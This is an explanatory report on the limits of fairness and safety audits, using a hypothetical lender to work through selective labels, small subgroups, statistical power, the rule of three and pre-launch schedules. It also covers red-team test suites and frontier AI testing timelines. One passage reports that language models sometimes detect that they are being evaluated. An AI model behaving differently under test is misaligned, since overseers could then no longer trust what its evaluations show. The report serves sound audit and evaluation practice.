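Random approvals narrow the range most and need the weakest assumptions, because the lender sees outcomes for a random sample of the people it would have rejected. They are also expensive. Choosing people for the experiment by race would raise legal problems, so to reach 100 rejected members of group B, the lender would have to approve a random tenth of all 16,000 rejected applicants, or 1,600 people. If only 2,600 of the 16,000 would have repaid, as in the earlier illustration, about 1,340 of those 1,600 loans would default.

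Lenders who have tried this therefore limited it to borderline cases. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) reports an experiment with a South African lender whose staff sorted rejected applicants into 787 marginal cases and 705 hopeless ones. Software then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for approval, but staff, whose pay depended partly on how their loans performed, lent to only 53% of them. The loans appeared to be profitable, though less so than the lender's usual ones. The experiment gives an auditor no information about the 705 people who were never eligible. Because staff chose which of the 325 to fund, the borrowers were also not a random sample of marginal applicants. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that used a scoring model to approve marginal applicants with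 a preset probability, which in principle leaves staff less room to choose.

Comparing reviewers costs nothing extra, because the decisions already exist. If the lender assigned applications to its officers at random, lenient and strict officers saw similar people, so the lenient officers' records show how some of the people whom strict officers refused would have behaved. Many companies break this assumption by sending difficult cases to senior staff. The method also assumes that a borrower's behaviour does not depend on who approved the loan. Even if both assumptions hold, nobody knows how the people whom the lenient officers refused would have behaved. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose method D'Amour explains, improve on using only the most lenient reviewers. They take the known good outcomes from whichever set of reviewers has more of them, and separately do the same for the known bad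 outcomes.

Auditors who use outside credit records to fill in missing outcomes assume that someone who repaid another lender would have repaid this one. That may be false if the other loan was smaller or cheaper. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) use default on other credit products as a stand-in to limit how far the missing outcomes can differ from the known ones, without assuming the two are identical.

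A lender that has to pay for each record should choose carefully which ones to buy. Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid some of those outcomes, and compared ways of recovering them. Looking up about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen by how much each could change the answer, removed a median 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random.

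*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes wherever experts consistently agree, on the assumption that they can probably predict those outcomes. This is reasonable if the agreement comes from skill. But if the loan officers share a prejudice against group B, the method will fill in outcomes that match the prejudice, and the officers' decisions will look correct in the audit.

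### Assuming how different rejected applicants are

When no further evidence is available, an auditor can state an assumption about how much riskier rejected applicants are than similar approved ones, then relax it and show how the result changes. Rambachan and colleagues did this with 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to loans. Among funded applications, a credit score's average squared error was 24% larger for people below the median income than for people above it. For that gap to disappear, unfunded applicants would have to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded details. A reader who knows the bank can judge whether that is plausible, much as the hypothetical lender's officers can judge whether 70% of those 300 newly approved applicants would repay.

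The lender may choose a limit that sounds cautious but is too tight. Approved borrowers in group B repaid at odds of nine to one. If the lender assumes that the odds for rejected applicants are at most three times worse, it will conclude that at least 75% of them would repay. If only 30% would repay, the odds are 21 times worse, and the lender's range excludes the true rate. Comparing people with the same income and credit history would make the difference smaller, but the lender cannot tell by how much from the approved borrowers' records.

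Banks also use reject inference, a set of statistical methods that estimate what rejected applicants would have done. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a study of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and seen 169 defaults. That study, which Bücker had co-written, used a method that needs a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but did not affect the bank's decision once repayment prospects and the applicant's other details are taken into account. Bücker found no such characteristic in these data or in a second, much larger data set. A bank trying to predict repayment will use every characteristic that helps, so the one the method needs has usually gone into the decision already.

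A simpler, common check provides even weaker evidence. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which describes a credit-scoring system for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody had observed whether any of the 264 would repay or default. The model and the human reviewers may have relied on the same features of an application, whether or not those features predict default.

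### Outcomes that arrive late

A three-year loan can default in its thirtieth month, long after a launch review. Until then, records of finished loans are misleading, because loans that end early are unusual. Suppose the lender made 1,000 three-year loans a year ago. So far 50 borrowers have defaulted, 50 have paid off their loans early, and 900 are still paying. Half of the finished loans ended in default, but the final default rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 5% to 95%, and is probably much closer to 5%.

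The team can use older loans whose final outcomes are all known, as Mansouri did with the LendingClub data. But those borrowers applied under different interest rates and in a different job market, perhaps through a branch instead of an app. The team can also use an early sign of the final outcome. Rambachan and colleagues counted defaults within five months. By then, only 2% of funded loans had defaulted.

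An early sign must have the same relationship to the final outcome in each group. Suppose 10% of borrowers in both groups eventually default, but a missed payment in the first five months precedes 40% of the defaults in group B and 60% of those in the other group, perhaps because members of group B more often do seasonal work and run into trouble later in the year. The early figures would be 4% for group B and 6% for the other group, so the lender would wrongly conclude that group B was safer. It can check for this problem using old loans, for which it has both the early sign and the final result, if it also has group labels.

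### Outcomes recorded through a poor substitute

Outcome data can be complete and still measure the wrong thing. In the best-known case, US health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes of extra care. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, such programmes are based on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so choosing patients becomes a matter of predicting future need. The developers had no direct record of need, so they trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care.

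In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so a patient correctly forecast to have low costs could still have serious health needs. Black patients made up 17.7% of those picked for extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised this to 46.5%.

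An ordinary disaggregated evaluation would have missed this, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs for each group and found little wrong. The researchers found the problem because they had a second measure, the number and severity of patients' chronic illnesses. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) explains that a second source is usually necessary because observational data alone cannot show whether a recorded difference between groups is real or comes from biased recording. It suggests comparing the outcome with other stand-ins, or having experts examine a subset of the records closely.

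The lender's repayment column has the same weakness. In both groups, 10% of approved borrowers are recorded as defaulting. If collections staff phoned late payers outside group B before recording a default, but did not phone those in group B, the equal rates would hide that group B had paid more reliably. An auditor should therefore ask who records a default and what happens in the weeks before. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that a data set's documentation cover such questions, including who chose the labels and whether they are proxies.

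### A product nobody has used

The lender has no applicants in the new region. The team can still check whether the model runs, whether its documents are in order and how it treats applications from the old region. Any claim about fairness or error in the new region needs evidence from another source.

Suppose that 20% of borrowers in the old region had moved house recently, and that 80% of them repaid, compared with 92.5% of settled borrowers. The overall repayment rate is 90%. If census figures suggest that half of the borrowers in the new region will have moved recently, the team can reweight its old results and predict a rate of about 86%. Reweighting corrects for the larger share of recent movers, but it assumes that each group repays at the same rate as in the old region, which the old data cannot confirm. If people in the new region move often because rental contracts there are short,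 recent movers may repay as reliably as anyone else, and the model will reject good applicants because they moved recently.

Data from a similar product may help. Another lender's file from the new region would show how borrowers there repay, but its labels would also be selective because they cover only people who applied to that lender at its prices and were approved.

The lender can use synthetic data, meaning artificial records made by a program, to test whether the software handles unusual combinations or missing fields, but not to learn who will repay. If the program learned from the old region's file, its records repeat that region's patterns. If the team wrote the rules itself, for example that recent movers default twice as often, an audit using those records measures the team's guess rather than actual repayment.

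Simulated users have a similar limit. A language model can play thousands of customers overnight and expose faults in a chat assistant that a small group of testers would miss. But the simulated customers may be more patient and write more clearly than real people who are worried about money. Users invented by people have the same problem. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that tried to understand how Black artists experienced its recommendation system by writing fictional profiles of them. A team member said that the profiles were "still basically what we imagined", and the team's blind spots remained.

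Staff test accounts are the cheapest substitute for real users, and they let people use the real product. Ten of the 12 practitioners in the study had tested products within their own teams, and participants reported that small groups of developers missed problems. On one translation project, nobody on the development team spoke the language they were testing.

### Asking users to help with the audit

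Deng and colleagues interviewed practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried involving users in audits. The practitioners had used interviews, focus groups, paid online workers and reporting tools inside the product. One team was building a model to predict who would donate to charity. After speaking with past donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database favoured privileged groups and reconsidered what the model should predict. Another team paid online workers to flag offensive sentences and found many that its model had missed.

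Finding the right people was harder than the teams expected. One team began listing combinations of identities to recruit and found that they "blew up into a billion different categories". Half of the participants relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers. A US company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries would offend anyone. The lender would have the same trouble in a region where it has no customers, and could ask a local advice charity to help it recruit.

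Testers who received no guidance misunderstood the task or gave too little detail to act on, but six participants feared that detailed guidance would lead testers to look only where the team had already looked. Some testers gave more searching criticism after a team explained the reasons for its product's design.

The results also need different treatment from ordinary survey answers. Suppose 100 people test the lender's application form, and the only ones who find a question insulting are the three who speak a minority language. A majority vote would approve the question by 97 to 3. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that the lone objector was often the person they most needed to hear from. But their managers wanted percentages, and when one practitioner offered "a complex story" instead, a product manager called them "distracting and counterproductive". Six participants in the study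 described fears about publicity, and one recalled testers who posted the worst output they could find on social media instead of reporting it to the company.

These accounts come from people who already believed in involving users. The study gives good evidence that users notice things developers miss, but little evidence of how often, because it did not measure how many more problems users found than staff did. Companies still seldom involve users early enough to influence the standard itself. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a dissertation on recommendation systems, Smith (2025) writes that users rarely help decide what fairness should mean for a product.

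### Why test inputs may not resemble real use

Even well-chosen testers behave differently from customers. Someone paid to fill in a loan form doesn't urgently need the loan and has no reason to overstate their income. Test files also tend to be complete, while real applicants may upload only part of a document, such as half a payslip. After launch, some people will learn which answers lead to approval and adjust theirs. The mismatch is worse for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot list in advance everything that people will ask them to do.

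Such models may also behave well in a conversation that looks like a test but differently in ordinary use. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their models sometimes detect an evaluation and note this in their written reasoning. An auditor can make tests more realistic by replaying real requests from an earlier product, with users' permission, but a company launching its first product has none to replay.

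### Effects that appear only at scale or over years

Some harms appear only once many people use a product. If the lender's model rejects most applicants from one district, local shops may lose customers and lay off staff, and borrowers who would have repaid may then default. The methods for selective labels that D'Amour describes assume that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. That assumption is reasonable when the model decides a few hundred loans but doubtful when it decides loans for a whole region. If several lenders buy the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to borrow anywhere, although each lender's own audit shows only one rejection.

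A model can also change the data later used to improve it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a setting where a company's decisions change people's later behaviour and the company sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. The paper constructs an example in which learning from accepted cases alone leads arbitrarily far from the stable model, which is the model that remains the best choice given the behaviour it causes. A single round of testing would not reveal this drift, because it builds up through repeated decisions and retraining.

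Before launch, a team can simulate such effects but not measure them, because the use that would cause them has not begun. The simulation's result depends on how the team assumes people and competitors will respond. Even in small experiments, effects can take time to appear. Karlan and Zinman's borrowers took out four-month loans, and the researchers surveyed them six to twelve months after they applied and checked their credit records after as long as 27 months. Borrowers were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, but they also reported more stress and depression, and the researchers warned that some harms might appear even later. The lender can at least record conditions in the new region before it arrives, such as how many people borrow, from whom and at what price, because these will be much harder to reconstruct once the model is in wide use.

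## Too few cases: small groups and rare failures

Even a file with no missing labels or outcomes can contain too few cases to answer a question. Suppose the hypothetical lender had recorded every applicant's race and wants to know whether its new model approves good borrowers in group B as often as other good borrowers. It knows who repaid only among people it once lent to, so it runs the model on their old applications. Of those who repaid, 900 were in group B and 20,700 were not. An audit of that size would usually detect a gap of 4 percentage points between the groups. For the 90 women under 25 among the 900, the gap would have to be about 13 points for the audit to usually detect it.

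### Sampling error, significance and power

The lender's past borrowers are a sample of the kind of people the model will be used on. Another set of borrowers would have produced a slightly different approval rate, even with the same model and lending conditions. The difference between a sample's rate and the true long-run rate is the sampling error. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of people. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many people. If the true approval rate is 75%, the standard error is 1.4 points with 900 people and 4.6 points with 90. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so a sample of 90 people would usually give a rate between 66% and 84%.

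A significance test at the 5% level flags an observed gap between groups only if a gap at least that large would appear by chance in no more than 5% of samples when the groups are truly equal. Power is the probability that the test flags a true gap of a given size, and auditors commonly aim for 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the test would flag with that power.

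An audit with low statistical power can easily miss a real gap and give false reassurance. Suppose the model's approval rate for good borrowers is 5 percentage points lower among women under 25 in group B than among borrowers outside the group. With only 90 such women, the audit would flag the gap about 19% of the time. When it did, it would overstate the gap, because an observed gap must reach about 9 points to be statistically significant in a group that small.

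### How many people an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs to compare two groups. It starts from the standard error of the gap, which is

SE = √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much individual results vary within each group. For an approval rate p, σ² is p(1 − p).

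The auditor chooses a tolerance U, which can be zero, and flags the model if the estimated gap exceeds U by more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is τ, 80% of estimates will be higher than τ − 0.84 SE. The audit therefore has 80% power when that value equals the cut-off:

τ − 0.84 SE = U + 1.96 SE, which gives τ − U = 2.80 SE

Squaring both sides, and writing w for the share of the total sample n that comes from the first group, gives the formula:

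n = 2.80² × (σ₁²/w + σ₂²/(1 − w)) ÷ (τ − U)²

The gap appears squared in the denominator, so finding a gap half as large takes four times as many people. Suppose the lender expects the model to approve 80% of good borrowers outside group B and 75% of those inside it. With equal groups and no tolerance, the lender needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05², or about 1,090 good borrowers in each group. The 1.96 allows for false alarms in both directions. An auditor looking only for a gap against group B could use 1.64 and would need about a fifth fewer people.

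The formula also shows how to divide a sample between the groups. The total is smallest when w = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂), a rule called Neyman allocation, which takes more people from the group whose results vary more. For approval rates of 80% and 75%, the best split is 48% to 52%, which needs only about four fewer people than equal groups. For rates of 95% and 50%, the best split is 30% to 70%.

Only about 4% of the lender's known repayers belong to group B, so an ordinary random sample would need about 14,650 repayers to get the same power as 2,180 split evenly between the groups. But the lender can use its whole file instead of a sample. With 20,700 people in the larger group, nearly all the sampling error comes from group B, and about 600 repayers from group B are enough to detect a gap of 5 points. The lender has 900, which is enough to detect a gap of about 4 points.

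Some fairness measures need more data than others because they use only part of the sample. A comparison of true positive rates, for example, uses only people who deserved approval, while a comparison of approval rates uses everyone. Singh and colleagues illustrated the difference with US census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They needed 855 people to detect the model's 9-point gap between Black and white people in positive predictions, and 1,379 to detect its 11-point gap in true positive rates. Larger gaps are easier to detect, so they would have needed roughly 1,900 people to detect a 9-point gap in true positive rates.

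These calculations need estimates of each group's rates before the audit begins, which the lender can take from the model's training data or a small pilot study. Singh and colleagues warn that adjusting the main study to a pilot's results can bias the answer unless the auditor combines the two studies correctly. The sample must also represent the people the lender will use the model to assess, so a precise result for the old region may be wrong for the new one.

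A tolerance makes a violation harder to prove. If the lender accepts gaps of up to 5 points, it would usually detect a violation with 900 repayers in group B only if the true gap were about 9 points or more. Singh and colleagues suggest that an internal auditor may prefer to reverse the burden of proof and presume that the model is unfair until the data show that the gap is within the tolerance. The lender could pass this test for group B as a whole if the true gap were close to zero. It almost certainly could not pass for the 90 women, however fair the model was, because the margin of error is about 9 points, which is larger than the tolerance.

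### What the lender's file can answer

The table applies the same calculation to four questions about the new model. It assumes the model approves 50% to 60% of all applicants, 75% to 80% of those who repaid and about half of those who defaulted.

| Approval rates compared | Group B | Everyone else | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2,000 | 38,000 | 3 points |
| People who repaid | 900 | 20,700 | 4 points |
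| Women under 25 in group B who repaid, against everyone outside group B who repaid | 90 | 20,700 | 13 points |
| People who defaulted | 100 | 2,300 | 14 points |

The lender's file is large enough to find any gap of 5 points or more on the first two questions, but too small to do so on the others. Comparing defaulters matters because a model that approves too many people who cannot repay leaves them in debt. The lender has only 100 defaulters in group B, partly because of good lending, since 90% of the group's borrowers repaid.

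Subgroups in real data sets become small just as quickly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age and race or ethnicity produced 32 groups, of which 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

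### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests many groups will probably flag some of them by chance. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a group that has no gap. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% across 10 such groups (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 81% across 32. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), by researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes a simulation that included ten groups with no true gap. At least one of the ten was flagged in 6 of 10 runs.

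False alarms can also lead engineers to make useless repairs. In the same simulation, the researchers trained a model with a penalty for every observed gap, however few people were used to measure it. In the smallest groups, which each had about six people who deserved a positive decision, the penalty reduced the average gap by 9 points on the training data but by less than 4 points on new data. Much of the apparent improvement came from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

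The simplest protection against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 groups, each test uses a level of about 0.16% instead of 5%. That keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests below 5%, but the auditor needs about twice as many people in each group to find the same gap.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an auditor flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It still depends on the quality of the individual tests. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compared four tests combined with this procedure, and two of them produced far too many false alarms at the group sizes studied.

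Using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the Intesa Sanpaolo researchers found significant gaps in true positive rates in about 61 of 221 groups in a US census data set. In a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants, half of whom they used for testing, they found such gaps in an average of 0.3 of 31 groups. The German result may mean that the model treated the groups similarly or that the groups were too small to reveal gaps, and an auditor cannot determine which by applying any correction.

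An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing the most important groups and measures before seeing any results. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, also urge auditors to report every measure they tested, because a company could otherwise publish only the most favourable one.

### Adapting the test to the size of the group

Many companies use a fixed threshold, such as a gap of 10 percentage points, for groups of every size. In a group of 20 people, changing two decisions moves the rate by that much. Ferrara and colleagues showed this by repeatedly splitting court data on reoffending into training and test sets. For one small group, the threshold indicated unfairness in roughly half of the 20 splits, while their own test gave the same result every time.

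Their method counts the positive and negative decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior (an assumption about which rates are plausible) and updates it with the counts. It then draws many possible pairs of rates from the result and flags the group if the middle 95% of the gaps between the two rates in each pair excludes zero. The lender would need the Bayesian calculation for its 90 women, because an approval rate of 75% leaves only 22 or 23 rejections.

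The large-sample formula can give far too narrow a range for tiny groups. For a group of two people in the US census data, its range for the gap was −20.4 to −19.2 points. If nobody in a group receives a positive decision, the estimated rate p is zero, so p(1 − p) is also zero and the formula gives the rate no uncertainty. With a flat prior, which favours no particular rate, the Bayesian range was −19 to 49 points. This range better reflects the uncertainty, but it depends heavily on the prior. A prior built from the training data gave a range of about −24 to 1 points.

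Some groups are too small for the test to flag. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group of 10 needs at least 6 rejections before the test detects a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% overall, the smallest group the test can flag has 35 members, and only if the model rejects all of them. Even without discrimination, it would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time, since 0.9³⁵ is about 0.025.

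The method has a weakness with very large samples, because it tests for any departure from exact equality. A lender with tens of millions of records could find a gap of a tenth of a point statistically significant, although it would matter little to applicants. A stated tolerance, like the one in the sample-size formula, avoids this.

### Borrowing, collecting and merging data

An auditor can also improve the estimate for a small group by using data from similar groups. Suppose the model approves 78% of good borrowers in group B but only 66% of the 90 women among them. The women's rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the true rates of such subgroups typically differ from the overall rate by about 4 points. The simplest method gives the women's rate a weight of 4²/(4² + 5²), or 39%, and the overall rate the remaining 61%. The combined estimate is about 73%.

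Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version. They fit a regression that predicts each group's result from sex, age, race and every combination of these, with a penalty that shrinks any effect the data do not strongly support. On two public data sets, this was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. The method adds some bias but has much less random error.

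That bias can hide the problem an auditor is looking for. If the model's true approval rate for the 90 women is 66%, the combined estimate hides 7 of the 12 percentage points between them and the rest of group B. The risk is greatest when a problem affects one group but none of its neighbours. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational testing, proposes borrowing less when the data suggest that groups differ. But the data from a very small group may be too noisy to reveal the difference.

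Collecting more data from the small group requires fewer assumptions but takes more time. To detect a gap of 5 points, the lender would need about 600 women under 25 in group B who had repaid. If its present file took five years to build, it would need about 33 years of lending at the same rate. It could reach 600 sooner by obtaining records from other lenders, but those records bring selection problems. If the question is only about approvals, more applications are enough.

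Merging small groups takes almost no effort, but it can hide errors. If the model approves one group of 90 people ten percentage points too rarely and another group of 90 ten points too often, their combined rate will look normal. Herlihy and colleagues report that auditors often merge small groups into a category such as "other" or leave them out, and may therefore never notice harm to them. National test reports in the US also omit results for groups with too few pupils. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* points out that this makes it harder to identify disparities and direct resources to the pupils affected.

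### When statistics cannot settle the question

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* defines the "certification boundary" as the sample size below which a gap cannot be confirmed. The researchers located it for one case by building a gap into artificial data. Their model gave a positive decision to 85% of deserving people in a large reference group and 70% of those in the small groups. They varied the number of deserving people in the small groups and counted how often the test found the 15-point gap.

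| Deserving people in the small group | Runs in which the test found the gap | Power predicted by the sample-size formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 11% |
| 30 | 52% | 43% |
| 120 | 95% | 95% |

The formula agrees well with the simulation, so a team can use it instead of a simulation to estimate the boundary for its own data. The boundary depends on the size of the gap. A group would need roughly nine times as many people for an audit to find a 5-point gap as reliably.

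The paper recommends labeling a group below the boundary as unresolved, rather than fair or unfair, and reporting its size, its observed gap and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. This matters because acting only on statistically significant gaps protects large groups better than small ones. An auditor can partly offset this by accepting more false alarms. Raising the significance level from 5% to 20% lowers the smallest detectable gap for the lender's 90 women from 13 points to about 10.

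Where the auditor suspects harm but has too few cases to confirm it, the paper advises looking at evidence about the process, including how the model reaches a decision, which details it uses, how group membership could affect those details, and what the company's staff do in practice. The lender could check whether its model treats a break in employment as a sign of risk, since that might penalise women who have taken maternity leave. Removing the break from a handful of applications can show that the model penalises it, but not how many creditworthy women the model rejects as a result.

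### The rule of three

Small numbers also limit what a team can conclude from finding no failures. Suppose the lender's software occasionally attaches another person's credit record to an application. The team runs 300 test applications and never sees the fault. It still can't conclude that the true failure rate is zero.

If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

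(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the lender can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects no more than about 1% of applications. It could still affect about 400 of the next 40,000 applicants. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

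Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups by age or sex. According to *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, a team needs 29 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If a person must judge each result, the team may have time for far fewer.

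*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight public test suites, most of which measure whether language models produce harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 items. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, so a model that answers all of them safely could still fail up to 0.57% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Suites of this size can therefore help detect common failures but are very weak at detecting rare ones. Comparing two models takes even more data. To confirm that a new model had halved a 1% failure rate, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model.

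### What breaks the rule of three

The rule assumes the trials are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting several pages from one bank statement, or several invoices in one supplier's format, as separate trials. If the software can read one page, it can probably read the others. Suppose the lender made its 300 test applications from 12 templates, with 25 versions of each. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 88 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation.

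The trials must also resemble real use. If every test application is complete, running more tests will not reveal a fault that occurs only with partial documents. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The real requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble deliberate attacks.

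Testers may also miss failures that do occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for harm, how many patients they included and how long they followed them. If the lender's reviewers notice only half the mismatched credit records, the upper limit doubles, from 1% to 2%. The team can measure the share that reviewers notice by planting some mismatches and counting how many they find.

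Skilled testers can sometimes provide stronger evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. When an expert makes a hundred attempts to break a system, adapting each one to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. But suppose the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If a dangerous model failed on 0.1% of fixed prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. To estimate the campaign's success rate against dangerous models, a team has to try it on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur reports that developers almost never publish such figures.

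A low overall failure rate can hide a high one in a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a system that is allowed to fail at most 5% of the time. It fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users, and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 random cases would pass the system about 85% of the time. It would include only about four people from the group, and even if the system worked for all four, its failure rate for the group could be as high as 53%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that an acceptable system meets the limit for a group this small, the auditor would need 31,200 random cases, about 312 of them from the group. With reliable group labels, the auditor could select 312 people from the group directly.

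## Short schedules: what fits before a launch date

An audit finding can change a product at launch only if it leaves engineers enough time to repair the product and test it again. The hypothetical lender has six weeks, or 30 working days, before it launches its new model. The table shows one plausible way to divide that time.

| Part of the audit | What the lender's team does | Working days | Ends on day |
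|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Asks the legal and privacy teams to approve the use of applicants' records | 5 | 5 |
| Labelling | Surveys past applicants about their race and waits for replies | 8 | 13 |
| Running tests | Runs the new model on old applications | 3 | 16 |
| Analysis | Compares groups, looks for mistakes in the tests and writes up the findings | 4 | 20 |
| Repair | Retrains the model | 6 | 26 |
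| Retesting | Repeats the tests on the repaired model | 4 | 30 |

The findings have to arrive by day 20, the end of week four, to leave the engineers time for ten days of work before launch. If the legal team takes a week longer than planned, which is common for requests to use data on race, the findings arrive at the end of week five and the engineers have only five days. The lender can then postpone the launch, keep its old model for longer, or release a model that it knows is faulty.

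The last useful date for a finding also depends on the fault. Changing the model's approval cut-off might take one day, plus four days of retesting, so a finding at the end of week five could still lead to that repair. The model might instead misjudge people the lender used to reject, because its training data has no repayment records for them. Collecting those records would take many months, so the last useful date for finding that fault would have passed before the audit began.

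Ten days is enough time for only one attempt at a repair. To have time for a second, the lender would need its findings by day 10, when it is still waiting for survey replies. The retest needs cases that the engineers did not use while making the repair. Otherwise, it may measure only how well the repair fits the cases they used. If the lender sets aside half of its records for the retest, the smallest gap it can reliably detect among good borrowers in group B rises from about 4 percentage points to about 6.

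### How much evidence fits into the time

Time also limits what a team can conclude from tests that find nothing wrong. Suppose two reviewers each spend 480 hours reading a chatbot's test conversations before launch. At two minutes per conversation, they read 28,800 in total. If none contains a serious failure, then by the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/28,800, or 1 in 9,600. At a million conversations a day, the chatbot could still fail about 100 times a day.

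480 hours is twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. On a schedule like the lender's, with four weeks before the last useful date, each reviewer would have at most 160 hours. Together they would read 9,600 conversations, and even if they found no failures, the chatbot could still fail as many as about 310 times a day. If they found a failure and the engineers repaired it, the reviewers would have to start counting again with the repaired chatbot.

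Hiring more reviewers speeds up this part of an audit. Twenty reviewers could read the 28,800 conversations in 48 hours of work each. But to lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the company would need to find no failures in three million conversations. Reading them would take 100,000 hours, or about a year for 50 people.

### Testing periods for general-purpose models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its models from months to days. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had become less thorough. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before its 2023 release, and that testers found some of its concerning capabilities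 only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had less than a week to test it.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*, Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

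The eight people were anonymous, but developers and outside evaluators have since published dates that partly support what they said. The blogger miclchen collected these in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's tests. The table shows some of the dates. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

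| Model and release date | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
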